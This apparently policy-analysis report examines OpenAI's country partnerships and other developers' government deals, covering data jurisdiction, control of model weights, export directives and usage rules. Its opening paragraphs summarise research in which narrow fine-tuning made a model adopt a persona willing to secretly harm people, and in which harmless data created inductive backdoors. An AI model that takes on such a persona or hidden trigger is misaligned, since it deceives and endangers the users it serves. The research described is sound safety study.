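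The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was just as insecure, so the model had apparently learned something about the assistant's character, roughly that it was willing to harm people secretly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified internal patterns associated with a "toxic persona" that became more active after such training. Training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behavior.

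Harmless training examples can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for example citing the telegraph as a recent invention. This is closer to localization, because the examples changed only the vocabulary. Training a model to write "Arabian Gulf" could in principle also teach it to answer like the sources that use the term, which include Gulf governments.

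None of these experiments trained a model to follow a government's political line, and they don't suggest that a chatbot loyal to a monarchy would turn against humanity. A more plausible side effect is general deference to governments. The work of Waight and colleagues contains a hint of this, since several commercial models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. But those models learned from web text, and the researchers don't know exactly what was in it.

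The security-class result may also suggest a way to limit the damage. If the answers used for training include the statement "local law prevents me from giving these arguments" instead of silently leaving the arguments out, the model might learn to follow a local rule rather than to mislead people. This is a guess, but OpenAI could test it with little compute by training two copies of a small model, one on each kind of example, and comparing their answers about other countries.

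### The missing test

An independent team could put the same 200 questions to the global and country versions, in English and the local language, ten times each, for a total of 8,000 answers. Half of the questions would be about the partner country's politics, history and law, and the other half would be the same questions about a different country. Before the test, experts who disagree with each other politically would list the facts each answer should include. Raters fluent in both languages, who didn't know which version had written an answer, would count the missing facts, the false statements and the notices telling users that something was left out. Even a polite deflection would count as an omission. Lipphardt compared 12 locations and 13 languages in a dissertation and found that rates of content moderation differed by up to 60% between locations, so the team should also run the test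 from inside the country.

The most important number would be the share of answers that omit facts without a notice. If the global version omitted as much as the country version in the same language, the cause would probably be the training data or a restriction that both versions share. If only the country version omitted facts, and only on questions about the partner, the adaptation would be the likely cause. A legal omission with an accurate notice would be within OpenAI's rules, though the team should still report it.

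OpenAI would have to give the team access to any version that only officials can use, along with its standing instructions, because a restriction might apply only in one ministry's product. The team would also have to repeat the test when OpenAI replaced the underlying model. Estonia would be a good place to start because its version is already in schools and its government has little obvious reason to fear the result.

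## Does the partner country gain control of its AI?

A typical OpenAI deal gives the partner country some control over how it uses AI, and sometimes over where its data is stored, but OpenAI keeps the model. OpenAI has said it is not trying to help countries own their models, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University survey of what American companies sell to governments. The survey counted 18 OpenAI for Countries initiatives in June 2026. About half involved Stargate and six were only about education, so many of the deals did not include a data center in the partner country.

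### Where the machines stand and whose courts can reach the data

If a partner country gets a data center, its clearest gain in control is over location. Stargate UAE is in the UAE, so the government can send inspectors or police into it. OpenAI also offers data residency to customers in Europe and Asia, which means storing and processing their data locally.

Hosting data in the partner country gives that country's courts authority over it but doesn't remove the authority of American courts. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, which are to operate Stargate UAE, are both American. If either company could read a tax file stored in Abu Dhabi, an American court could probably order it to produce the file.

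Meinhardt and colleagues describe arrangements that give more protection. Microsoft lets some customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that it can't read their stored files. Unless the chips themselves keep the data sealed off, this helps less with AI, because the software has to decrypt a question before a model can answer it. In France, a company majority-owned by the defense group Thales runs a cloud built on Google's technology. Because the operator is French, it is much harder for an American court to get the data. OpenAI's German partnership, in which SAP provides the cloud service, is closer to this arrangement than Stargate UAE is.

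Meinhardt and colleagues write that countries short of capital may also trade high-quality national data for access, as Iceland did in a partnership with OpenAI to preserve its language. Iceland may well have benefited, since few companies would otherwise put much effort into Icelandic. But a country can't easily take its data back once a developer has trained a model on it.

### Who owns the chips

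Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, says that UAE companies and funds are buying American chips, and that the ambassador confirmed the first delivery in May 2026. It doesn't say which data center received the chips.

Because the UAE owns the chips, G42 could in principle run another model on them if OpenAI left. Norway's government has no such option at the site in Narvik, which is privately owned.

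But G42 can't use its chips however it likes. It has announced a plan to verify where each advanced American chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorized. It also intends to track the computing work cryptographically. The chips will run in what G42 calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. If the plan works, American officials could detect uses of the chips that G42's export license didn't allow, and could refuse the next shipment. G42 accepts this supervision because it makes further shipments more likely.

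### Why OpenAI keeps the weights

OpenAI's security paper of May 2025 covers access to the company's information systems, intellectual property and models. In it, OpenAI promises that "no individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval". OpenAI lists hardware-based security and strong cryptography among the protections but doesn't describe the design. In a common design, the model's weights arrive encrypted, and a chip receives the key only after proving that it is running approved software. Local engineers can then repair the machines without being able to copy the model.

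OpenAI has good reasons for this. A thief who copied the weights could run the model indefinitely, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests and pass it on to others, and OpenAI couldn't recall it. The stolen model could help plan a cyberattack on anyone in the world, so OpenAI's caution also benefits people in countries without any deal.

Only OpenAI can decide whether the model runs, which keeps the weights safe but makes the partner dependent. If OpenAI withheld the keys, Abu Dhabi would have working computers but no OpenAI model to run on them. The government can't keep an older version that it has tested and trusts, or hire another company to maintain it. It also can't examine the model for hidden behavior, because OpenAI's offer doesn't allow partners to inspect or modify the underlying system, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

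OpenAI also promises to evaluate the risks before it deploys each new model. It says some advanced models may pose risks that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments". It judges those risks under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Extra caution clearly makes sense at a site that Iran has threatened to attack, but the review means that a country can pay for a data center and still not be entitled to the newest model. The paper sets no deadline for a review and gives the partner government no part in it.

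The paper also lists three principles behind OpenAI for Countries: maintaining OpenAI's technology leadership, building an international coalition around American-built democratic AI, and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A partner's ability to develop frontier AI independently would conflict somewhat with the first and third.

### Who decides how the model behaves

The partner can shape the model's behavior through instructions, local documents and filters, but only within limits that OpenAI sets and can change. This is the "steering" that Jason Kwon said countries would provide. A school that wants lessons to follow the national curriculum may need no more control than this.

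The US government has recently gained some influence over models before their release. Altman said OpenAI made many changes to GPT-5.6 during talks with American officials (Fortune, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure an Anthropic model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). The discussions with Anthropic were mainly about cybersecurity, so they don't show that the government is editing political answers. But governments such as those of Greece and Chile have no comparable opportunity to ask for changes. Britain comes closest, because its AI Security Institute tests some American models before release, though it can't hold one back.

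### Who can switch it off

OpenAI can suspend an account or stop running a model, and the US government can order it to do so. The best evidence of the government's power comes from Anthropic, whose models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline worldwide in June 2026. Fable 5 was the version for general use, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organizations.

On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for everyone to ensure compliance. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It had seen this method find only minor, already known software flaws, and it called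 the directive a misunderstanding. The government relaxed the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release.

A data center at home would not have helped, because the directive was based on the user's nationality. It would have applied equally to an Emirati official using Fable in Abu Dhabi and a French engineer using it in California. No OpenAI country deal was involved, but OpenAI's models fall under the same American export law.

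The practical damage was probably limited, because Anthropic's other models kept working and Fable was only three days old. A ministry whose services ran on an older Claude model may not have noticed anything. Still, Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. The next such order could cover a model that people have relied on for a year.

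Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners that the US government had approved, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). The headline of Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) suggests that none of OpenAI's partner governments abroad could take part. OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days later, on July 9. That delay does little harm by itself, and OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", as The Journal reported. But the episode shows that being a country partner didn't secure early access.

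Washington can also delay the hardware. Kazakhstan, which belongs to OpenAI's education program, faced long delays in getting its first supercomputer because of American controls on Nvidia chips, Meinhardt and colleagues write. OpenAI dropped or paused its plans in Norway and Britain for its own reasons. These countries lost or waited for something they had expected, not a service they were already using. There appears to be no public example of OpenAI or Washington cutting off an existing service to punish a partner government.

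Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, argues that such a punishment is unlikely. He describes the June directive as a hasty response to a security scare, using the only tool the administration had. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he writes, it could do so without making its most profitable companies shut off their services. His argument about motive is convincing, but losing its software would harm a hospital whether or not Washington intended the harm.

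Reiners wants the US to guarantee access. Roberto Viola, the European Union's senior digital official, asked for such a guarantee when he went to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, but he came back without even an informal promise. According to The Jerusalem Post, leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, but Reiners reports that the controls tightened afterward. If the European Union can't get a guarantee, a smaller country probably can't either.

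### Three routes to sovereign AI

A government that finds this dependence too risky can run an open-weight model on its own machines or train its own model. In both cases it holds the weights, so no foreign company can switch the model off.

Reiners describes the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run. This slightly overstates their performance, since the best of them are still some months behind, but the gap matters little for sorting forms or summarizing letters. Chinese models also carry the effects of China's content rules, which a country that chooses one can try to train away if it has people with the skills.

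A server that could run a model with a trillion weights would cost roughly $600,000. Stored at one byte per weight, the model needs about a terabyte of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips has more than twice that, which leaves room for users' conversations. Epoch AI's estimate for the first two buildings of Stargate UAE works out at about $75,000 per chip, including a share of the building. One server might be enough for a ministry, but certainly not for a whole country.

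The UAE has also taken the third route, with national models that include Jais and Falcon. Falcon-H1-34B has 34 billion weights. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token of text, so 10 trillion tokens would require about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations. An H100 chip at 40% of its top speed would need about 1.4 million hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, the final training run would cost around $4 million. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add a good deal more.

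The first two buildings of Stargate UAE could in principle do that much computing in six hours, so the UAE clearly has enough computing power to train models of this size. A frontier model takes far more computing, as well as research staff and methods that few organizations have. The best evidence that Jais and Falcon aren't substitutes for a frontier model is that Abu Dhabi uses OpenAI's models to check permits, and that G42, which helped make Jais, now helps sell OpenAI's models.

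| | Partnership with a US developer | Open-weight model on national machines | National model, such as Falcon or Jais |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in 2026 | The highest, though the newest models may come late | Some months behind the best American models | Well behind the frontier, but can be good in the local language |
| Cost | From $20 a month for one ChatGPT Plus user to $37.9 billion for all of Stargate UAE | About $600,000 for one eight-chip server, plus staff and power | About $4 million for one training run at Falcon's size, plus staff, data, experiments and the machines to run it |
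| What the country controls | Its instructions and documents, and sometimes the site and the chips | The weights, the data and how the model behaves | The same, plus what goes into the training |
| Exposure to foreign decisions | High, because the developer or Washington can withdraw the model | Low for the existing system, but new chips and better models come from abroad | Low for the finished model, but the chips still come from abroad |

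The server and training estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Even so, the first two routes differ less in cost than one might expect, because a government can start small with either. The main difference is that a partnership provides access to a better model, but a country can keep an open-weight model.

### Are vendors selling the appearance of sovereignty?

Critics accuse companies of "sovereignty washing" when they sell products as sovereign but the customers still depend on them. Meinhardt and colleagues think the products give countries some real control, particularly over where their data is. But they see a paradox, because buying control from an American company also makes a country more reliant on that company. Switching suppliers often doesn't help, because the strongest rivals are also American and subject to the same government.

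Others object to companies turning sovereignty into a product. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares today's offers with the struggle over sovereign oil, and recommends measuring how much technology passes to the buyer. This is a useful test for Stargate UAE. The UAE supplies the land and energy while a foreign company keeps the technology that makes them valuable, as happened in oil states under foreign concessions. Tech Policy Press illustrates how loosely people use the language of sovereignty with a French-sponsored event to build a European AI stack, whose partners included the Emirati company G42 and the American company Nvidia.

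The charge is only partly fair to OpenAI. Its security paper clearly states that the company keeps the weights, so a minister who reads it won't be misled. But OpenAI also promises "sovereign AI", which most people would take to mean control. Listing what the partner does and doesn't control would be more honest.

The best reply to the critics is that no country controls every layer. Even the United States relies on Taiwan to make most of its advanced chips and on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make them. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, reports that most people consider complete self-sufficiency unfeasible. It suggests that countries instead want "AI agency", the ability to make choices in their own interest. James Landay, one of Meinhardt's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that the task is to find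 the right degree of mutual dependence rather than to eliminate dependence.

On this view, a country may sensibly prefer access to a frontier model over control of a weaker one. For example, if attackers have the best models, a cyber defense agency with a slightly worse one may miss a flaw that they find, and full control of its model's weights would do little to help. By contrast, an older model is probably good enough for checking food imports.

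Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that if the gap to the frontier is only a few percentage points, closing it may not justify the cost of an all-out race. She would have Europe build smaller, more efficient models and work with like-minded countries. She also pointed out that the fear of being left behind benefits the companies selling the technology. Her argument is strong for everyday office work but much weaker for security, and it depends on open models keeping up. The Stanford memo treats whether they will as a central uncertainty. If the best closed models pull far ahead, countries without access to them will lose more, and Washington's power to withhold them will grow.

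Some partners also have leverage. OpenAI would hesitate to cut off Abu Dhabi, which provides it with buildings, customers and capital. Chile has no comparable leverage. According to the memo, this kind of leverage may work only once, because the other side will then look for alternatives.

Most governments could use a frontier model where it clearly does better and keep an open-weight model ready for essential services. Abu Dhabi is in a good position to do this, because other companies' models could presumably use its machine-readable regulations too. It could test this by running the food-import checks on an open-weight model for a week and counting how many more mistakes officials had to correct.

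## How do other developers work with governments?

Governments can choose from several large developers besides OpenAI. Singapore has signed with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the French developer Mistral also lists Singapore among the governments it works with. Using several suppliers makes a country less dependent on any one company, but not less dependent on the US government, since three of these four developers are American.

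### Microsoft's binding agreement with G42

Microsoft made a conditional deal in Abu Dhabi a year before Stargate UAE. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Fortune, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a contract between the two companies, which drafted it in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft (2024) called it the first binding agreement of its kind. By September, Microsoft was describing both governments as overseeing the work (*Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world*, 2024).

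The agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. Much of this resembles what the Commerce Department later required of G42 for its own chips. Unlock Blockchain reports that the deal also included removing Huawei equipment.

This gave Washington an indirect way to supervise G42. Microsoft had a board seat and an enforceable contract, and because it needed export licenses for its own chips, it had good reason to watch for violations. But Microsoft seems to have published only summaries of the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what "responsible AI" obliges G42 to do, or whether the agreement restricts how UAE agencies use AI on residents.

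Microsoft did then get chips into the UAE. In its November 2025 account of its plans there, the company wrote that licenses from the Biden administration had let it bring in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. A GB300 has roughly eight times the computing power of an A100, so this was probably around 8,000 chips, far fewer than the 35,000 GB300s in the later approval for G42 and Humain.

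Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to 2029, and stresses that it isn't raising this money there. At Stargate UAE, by contrast, the Emirati side pays for most of the site. G42's subsidiary Khazna is to supply another 200 megawatts for Microsoft, which Zawya reported would start coming online before the end of 2026. (This is apparently separate from the first phase of Stargate UAE, which happens to be the same size.)

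The war with Iran doesn't seem to have deterred Microsoft from investing in the Gulf. In September 2026 it announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). A month later, Gulf Times' *Meeza, Microsoft to bring Microsoft Sovereign Private Cloud to Qatar* (2026) reported that Microsoft was partnering with Meeza, a Qatari data center company. Sovereign Private Cloud runs Microsoft's software in a local data center, which gives the customer more control over its data.

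Microsoft judges its work by "how our technology empowers others to achieve more", a looser standard than OpenAI's promise to all of humanity. Most of the work it lists for the UAE is for people there, such as training for a million of them by the end of 2027. The exception is a project in which a Microsoft laboratory in Abu Dhabi has helped researchers train language models for languages spoken in Malawi, Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The market for these models is small, so few commercial developers would have taken on the project.

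Microsoft is also a rare public example of a company withdrawing services from a government customer over misuse. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a massive scale. Microsoft acted because of this reporting, which suggests its own monitoring had not caught the problem.

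### Google's national partnerships

Google DeepMind runs National Partnerships for AI, Google's closest equivalent to OpenAI for Countries. It describes the program as tailored to each country and as part of its mission to benefit humanity. Partners include Britain, Singapore, South Korea, Indian institutions and the US Department of Energy. Google DeepMind invites other governments to join but does not publish criteria for choosing them.

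Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), Google "will seek to develop" a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. British scientists get priority access to several research tools, including AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of genetic changes. The government's AI Security Institute gets priority access to frontier models for testing. The memorandum lasts 36 months, commits no money, and is not legally binding.

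Scientists elsewhere may have to wait because British scientists get priority. But a discovery about a disease can help patients anywhere, which is less true of a faster permit office. The safety tests could also help people outside Britain, since Google sells the same models worldwide.

Google's May 2026 agreement with Singapore covers health research, start-ups and teacher training. *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026), from the digital ministry, MDDI, also describes work on safety tests in several languages.

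Google seems to let governments adapt its models quite deeply. Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which supplies technology to the police, prisons and immigration services, planned to fine-tune Gemini, according to The Edge Singapore. It would do this on Google hardware installed on the agency's own premises. Google Cloud also offers Gemini on systems with no connection to outside networks. Such a system protects secrets well, but Google can't monitor how a government uses it without that government's permission.

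Google has weakened its written limits. In 2018 it promised not to develop AI for weapons or AI whose main purpose was surveillance. It dropped those promises in February 2025 and now commits to making its products "align with" human rights. Human Rights Watch (2025) criticized Google for not explaining how it would do this. A general Google policy still bans some uses of its generative AI, such as monitoring people without their consent.

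Google recently agreed to let the US military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Fortune (2026) reported that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. A similar protest in 2018 had made Google give up a military contract, but this time management kept the deal. There is no sign that Google has offered the same terms to a government whose laws punish criticism.

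### What Anthropic has agreed to, and what it refuses

Anthropic has also been signing memorandums, though it doesn't seem to have a named country program. The Australian Government (2026) published the full text of its agreement with Anthropic, which mostly covers safety research, economic data and skills. Anthropic ties the deal closely to its mission of developing AI safely. Anthropic (2026) describes cooperation with Australia's AI Safety Institute as central, and it announced AUD$3 million for research partnerships at the same time.

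Under the memorandum, Anthropic commits to "upholding Australia's laws and values", and the parties will explore "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". These two aims are easy to reconcile in Australia, but in the UAE, upholding the law could mean helping to suppress criticism protected by democratic values. The memorandum has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no advantage in government purchasing.

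Rwanda's three-year memorandum focuses more on supplying AI. Government developers get Claude, training and credits, and Anthropic will support health goals such as eliminating cervical cancer. The deal also formalizes an earlier gift of 2,000 Claude Pro licenses for educators, worth about $480,000 a year at $20 a month each. Anthropic presents the partnership as letting Rwanda decide how to introduce the technology. Freedom House rates Rwanda as not free, so Anthropic evidently doesn't limit its partnerships to democracies, which seems right for work on malaria and cervical cancer.

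*Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reported that Singapore's memorandum of October 2026 includes exchanges on testing models. In Britain, Anthropic is helping to build an assistant for the government's website, which will at first serve people looking for work.

Anthropic's rules on use are stricter than OpenAI's in some areas. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force since November 12, 2026 bans weapons development and tracking people without their consent. Customers may not use Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest, or to identify content for a government to censor. A police force that used Claude to flag critics on social media would break several of these rules. The rules may not prevent a ministry from telling its own chatbot to avoid a subject.

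For high-risk decisions about a person, such as those affecting legal rights or medical treatment, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" Claude's recommendation. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. OpenAI's usage policies require only human review.

The main weakness of Anthropic's usage policy is that the company can write different terms for a government if it considers the safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example. The bans on censorship, domestic surveillance and weapons stayed in place. When deciding on exceptions, Anthropic considers how much independent and democratic oversight an agency has. That should count heavily against the UAE's security services, but Anthropic sets no minimum level of oversight.

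Some governments have broken the rules anyway. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media and government propaganda offices used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. It is encouraging that Anthropic found and disclosed this. Fake accounts are easier to detect than an official's misuse of an ordinary office assistant, since other companies and researchers can see the posts.

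Anthropic also publishes some limits on adaptation in its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, which serves roughly the same purpose as OpenAI's Model Spec. Companies and ministries that build on Claude can restrict the subjects it discusses and change many defaults, including its political balance. But Claude should still tell users when it can't help with something so they can look elsewhere, which would have helped the health ministry employee drafting the leaflet on HIV prevention. It also shouldn't manipulate users against their interests. However, the constitution covers only the general versions of Claude. Anthropic has acknowledged that some specialized models don't fully fit it, and these could include a model tuned for one government.

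Anthropic's rules brought it into conflict with the US government in early 2026, when it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, named the company a supply chain risk. Wingfield, Woo and colleagues report in *In Anthropic Feuds, the Personal Collides With the Political* that a memo from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also derailed the talks, so the dispute wasn't only about principles. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, but a federal judge later called the government's conduct retaliation.

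By October, federal agencies were getting more access to Claude. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) offers governments in the United States a 40% discount and reports that about 500 government organizations use Claude. Anthropic had refused a powerful customer within the U.S. government and was still selling to the rest of it. It could also defend itself in an independent court, which a developer in a dispute with Abu Dhabi could not count on.

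### Anthropic's change of mind about Gulf money

*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) recounts that Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024. That year Amodei also argued in an essay that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. In July 2025, WIRED obtained an internal message in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar after all.

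Amodei acknowledged that taking the Gulf's capital would "enrich dictators", and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he considered "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" too difficult a principle to run a business on, as The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reported. His main reason for taking the money was that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf capital, which competitors were already taking.

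Anthropic's CEO distinguished between accepting purely financial investment from Gulf states and building frontier AI there. An Anthropic spokesperson told WIRED, in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, that the supply chain for developing frontier models should stay on American soil. The distinction matters because a government that only holds shares doesn't host a data center it could seize.

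Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, met MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, during a tour of the Middle East in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025). MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 (Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026)). It invested again in May, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The National (2026) reported that MGX welcomed the company's spending on safety research, among other things.

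The Intercept (2026) criticized Anthropic for taking Abu Dhabi's money when it had just published a paper warning about authoritarian governments in general. The company's opposition to such governments apparently extended only to China. The criticism of Anthropic's consistency seems fair, but it is harder to show that the money has changed anything Anthropic does.

MGX's direct power as a shareholder is probably small, because each $1 billion bought only about 0.1% of the company at May's valuation. The more serious danger is the next round of funding. In the memo, Amodei worried that the promise of future investment could give Gulf funds some soft power, and he proposed to hold firm if they asked for more. OpenAI has the same problem, and it also depends on Abu Dhabi for a data center and for sales.

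Anthropic also has some connection to the UAE's infrastructure. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that its chips in the UAE provide access to Anthropic's models, and Khazna is building more capacity for Microsoft. Sheikh Tahnoon therefore controls a company that builds data centers where Claude may run, and he chairs a fund that owns part of Anthropic. Microsoft is the intermediary and operates the service, but "purely financial" now describes the investment better than the whole relationship.

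Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and in xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. MGX stands to profit whichever of the three wins the most business, and a government that switches from OpenAI to Anthropic would still be using a company in which Abu Dhabi has invested.

### Mistral's offer of European independence

Mistral presents its program, AI for Citizens, as the opposite of buying from a large American company. Mistral AI's *Announcing AI for Citizens* warns against "one size fits all" AI and describes most current products as closed and opaque. Helping one state shape its own AI fits easily with Mistral's mission, since its slogan is "frontier AI in your hands" and it makes no comparable promise to benefit all of humanity.

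Luxembourg entered a strategic partnership with Mistral AI in June 2025. Its prime minister, Luc Frieden, wanted "European-style artificial intelligence with a Luxembourg touch", according to the Luxembourg government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025). The Decoder reported that, according to the government, all the systems will run locally under local management. The first visible results are modest and sensible: an assistant called Lumi that helps ministries build simpler digital services, and a government website that explains the projects to the public.

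The defense ministry has a separate contract with Mistral. In January 2026, France awarded Mistral a broader framework agreement that gives the French armed forces and several public research bodies access to the company's models and services (The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026)).

Mistral's strongest selling point for a European government is that the US government can't order it to withdraw a model, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June. Mistral also releases the weights of some of its models, and a government can keep using those even if Mistral fails. But its models have generally trailed the best American ones. It is also unclear what a "Luxembourg touch" means, since it could be anything from better Luxembourgish to a different account of politics. Neither government has published details of how far it may change the models' answers.

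### Chinese models that need no agreement

A government can download the weights of many Chinese models without signing anything. It can then do its own post-training, for example to remove a model's refusals or make it follow a political line, and the developer may never find out. If the result is bad, the government can start again from the original weights.

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license, which lets anyone, including a government, use and change it and sets no rules on surveillance or propaganda. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the similarly permissive Apache license. OpenAI's open-weight models give a government much the same freedom, so that freedom depends more on whether people can download a model than on whether its developer is Chinese or American.

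Some governments use this freedom for good purposes. AI Singapore, a state-funded program, adapted a Qwen model to Southeast Asian languages for its SEA-LION project in 2025. Alibaba helped, but the license would have allowed AI Singapore to do it alone. A government in a poor country could do something similar for a language that no American company finds profitable.

The Chinese government mostly offers training and shared institutions, and leaves companies to provide the models. In September 2024 it announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan "for Good and for All", which promised workshops for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presents respect for national sovereignty as a principle of its AI diplomacy. This may appeal to partner governments because China does not ask how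 they treat dissidents. Dissidents would have good reason to prefer OpenAI's rules, even though those rules are weak.

Government uptake is hard to measure. Download counts are public, but they don't show which downloads came from a ministry or whether anyone still uses the model. Reiners reported that some governments in the Middle East and Asia run DeepSeek and Qwen. Others may prefer not to disclose their use. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using DeepSeek's models and Huawei's chips, but her office soon retracted the remarks about Huawei. At the time, the US government was warning countries against using Huawei's AI chips.

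### How the developers compare

OpenAI has published more than its competitors about how far a country may change its models, but its rules leave large gaps. Anthropic has the most specific bans on government use. In the table, "unknown" means that we found no clear public rule or commitment, though private contracts may contain one.

| Developer | Published limits on adaptation | Published limits on government use | Infrastructure offered | Partner selection |
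|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model Spec and localization rules, strictest for consumer products | Usage policies, national security principles and red-line principles | Data centers, usually with partners who build and pay | Several factors for security work, but no minimum; unknown for ordinary deals |
| Anthropic | Constitution for general versions of Claude; unknown for specialized models | Bans on surveillance, censorship and weapons, with exceptions by contract | None promised to Australia or Rwanda | Democratic oversight counts when a government wants an exception; unknown for ordinary deals |
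| Google | Unknown | General list of banned uses; earlier pledges on weapons and surveillance dropped | Cloud, on-premises and disconnected systems | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Summary of the G42 agreement; limits on domestic use by the UAE unknown | Its own data centers and private clouds | Unknown |
| Mistral | Unknown for hosted models; few for open weights | Unknown | Local hosting in Luxembourg | Unknown |
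| Chinese developers | Almost none for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 | None in those two licenses; unknown for hosted services | Unknown for government contracts | None needed to download a model |

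## Can deals with individual states serve everyone?

OpenAI doesn't explain in one place how deals with single governments serve all of humanity, but its statements add up to an argument with four premises:

1. AI benefits people only if it fits their language, laws and values.
2. A government may speak for its people about what fits.
3. Adaptation stays within limits that protect everyone.
4. Country deals will reach people in countries without one, or at least won't harm them.

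If all four premises are true, country deals advance the promise to benefit everyone, but they could still leave most of the world with little. A premise can also be true of one deal and false of another, so the argument might hold for Estonia but not for the UAE.

### Does AI have to fit a country to benefit its people?

In its February 2026 statement on localization, OpenAI wrote that AI has to be "locally relevant" to deliver on its promise. That includes local languages, accents and laws, as well as cultural norms and values.

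Taken literally, the premise is false, because AI can help people without being adapted to their country. The UAE ranks first in the world for AI use without a known Emirati version of ChatGPT, and a drug that researchers find with AI works the same whatever language the patient speaks. But it is easy to accept the weaker claim that AI usually helps people more when it fits their language and law. A tenant facing eviction in Tallinn needs advice based on Estonian law, and she could lose her apartment if she follows advice based on California's.

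Values are harder, because people are sometimes better off with AI that doesn't fit the values around them. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, discusses two reasons in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). People have preferences about how others live, including their sexuality, and an AI that acted on those preferences could restrict other people's freedom. People also adapt their wishes to their circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may learn to want little. Imagine a young woman in a town where most people think wives shouldn't work. A chatbot that fit the town's values might steer her away from a nursing course. A chatbot that told her what her neighbors are likely to think and how to apply would serve her better.

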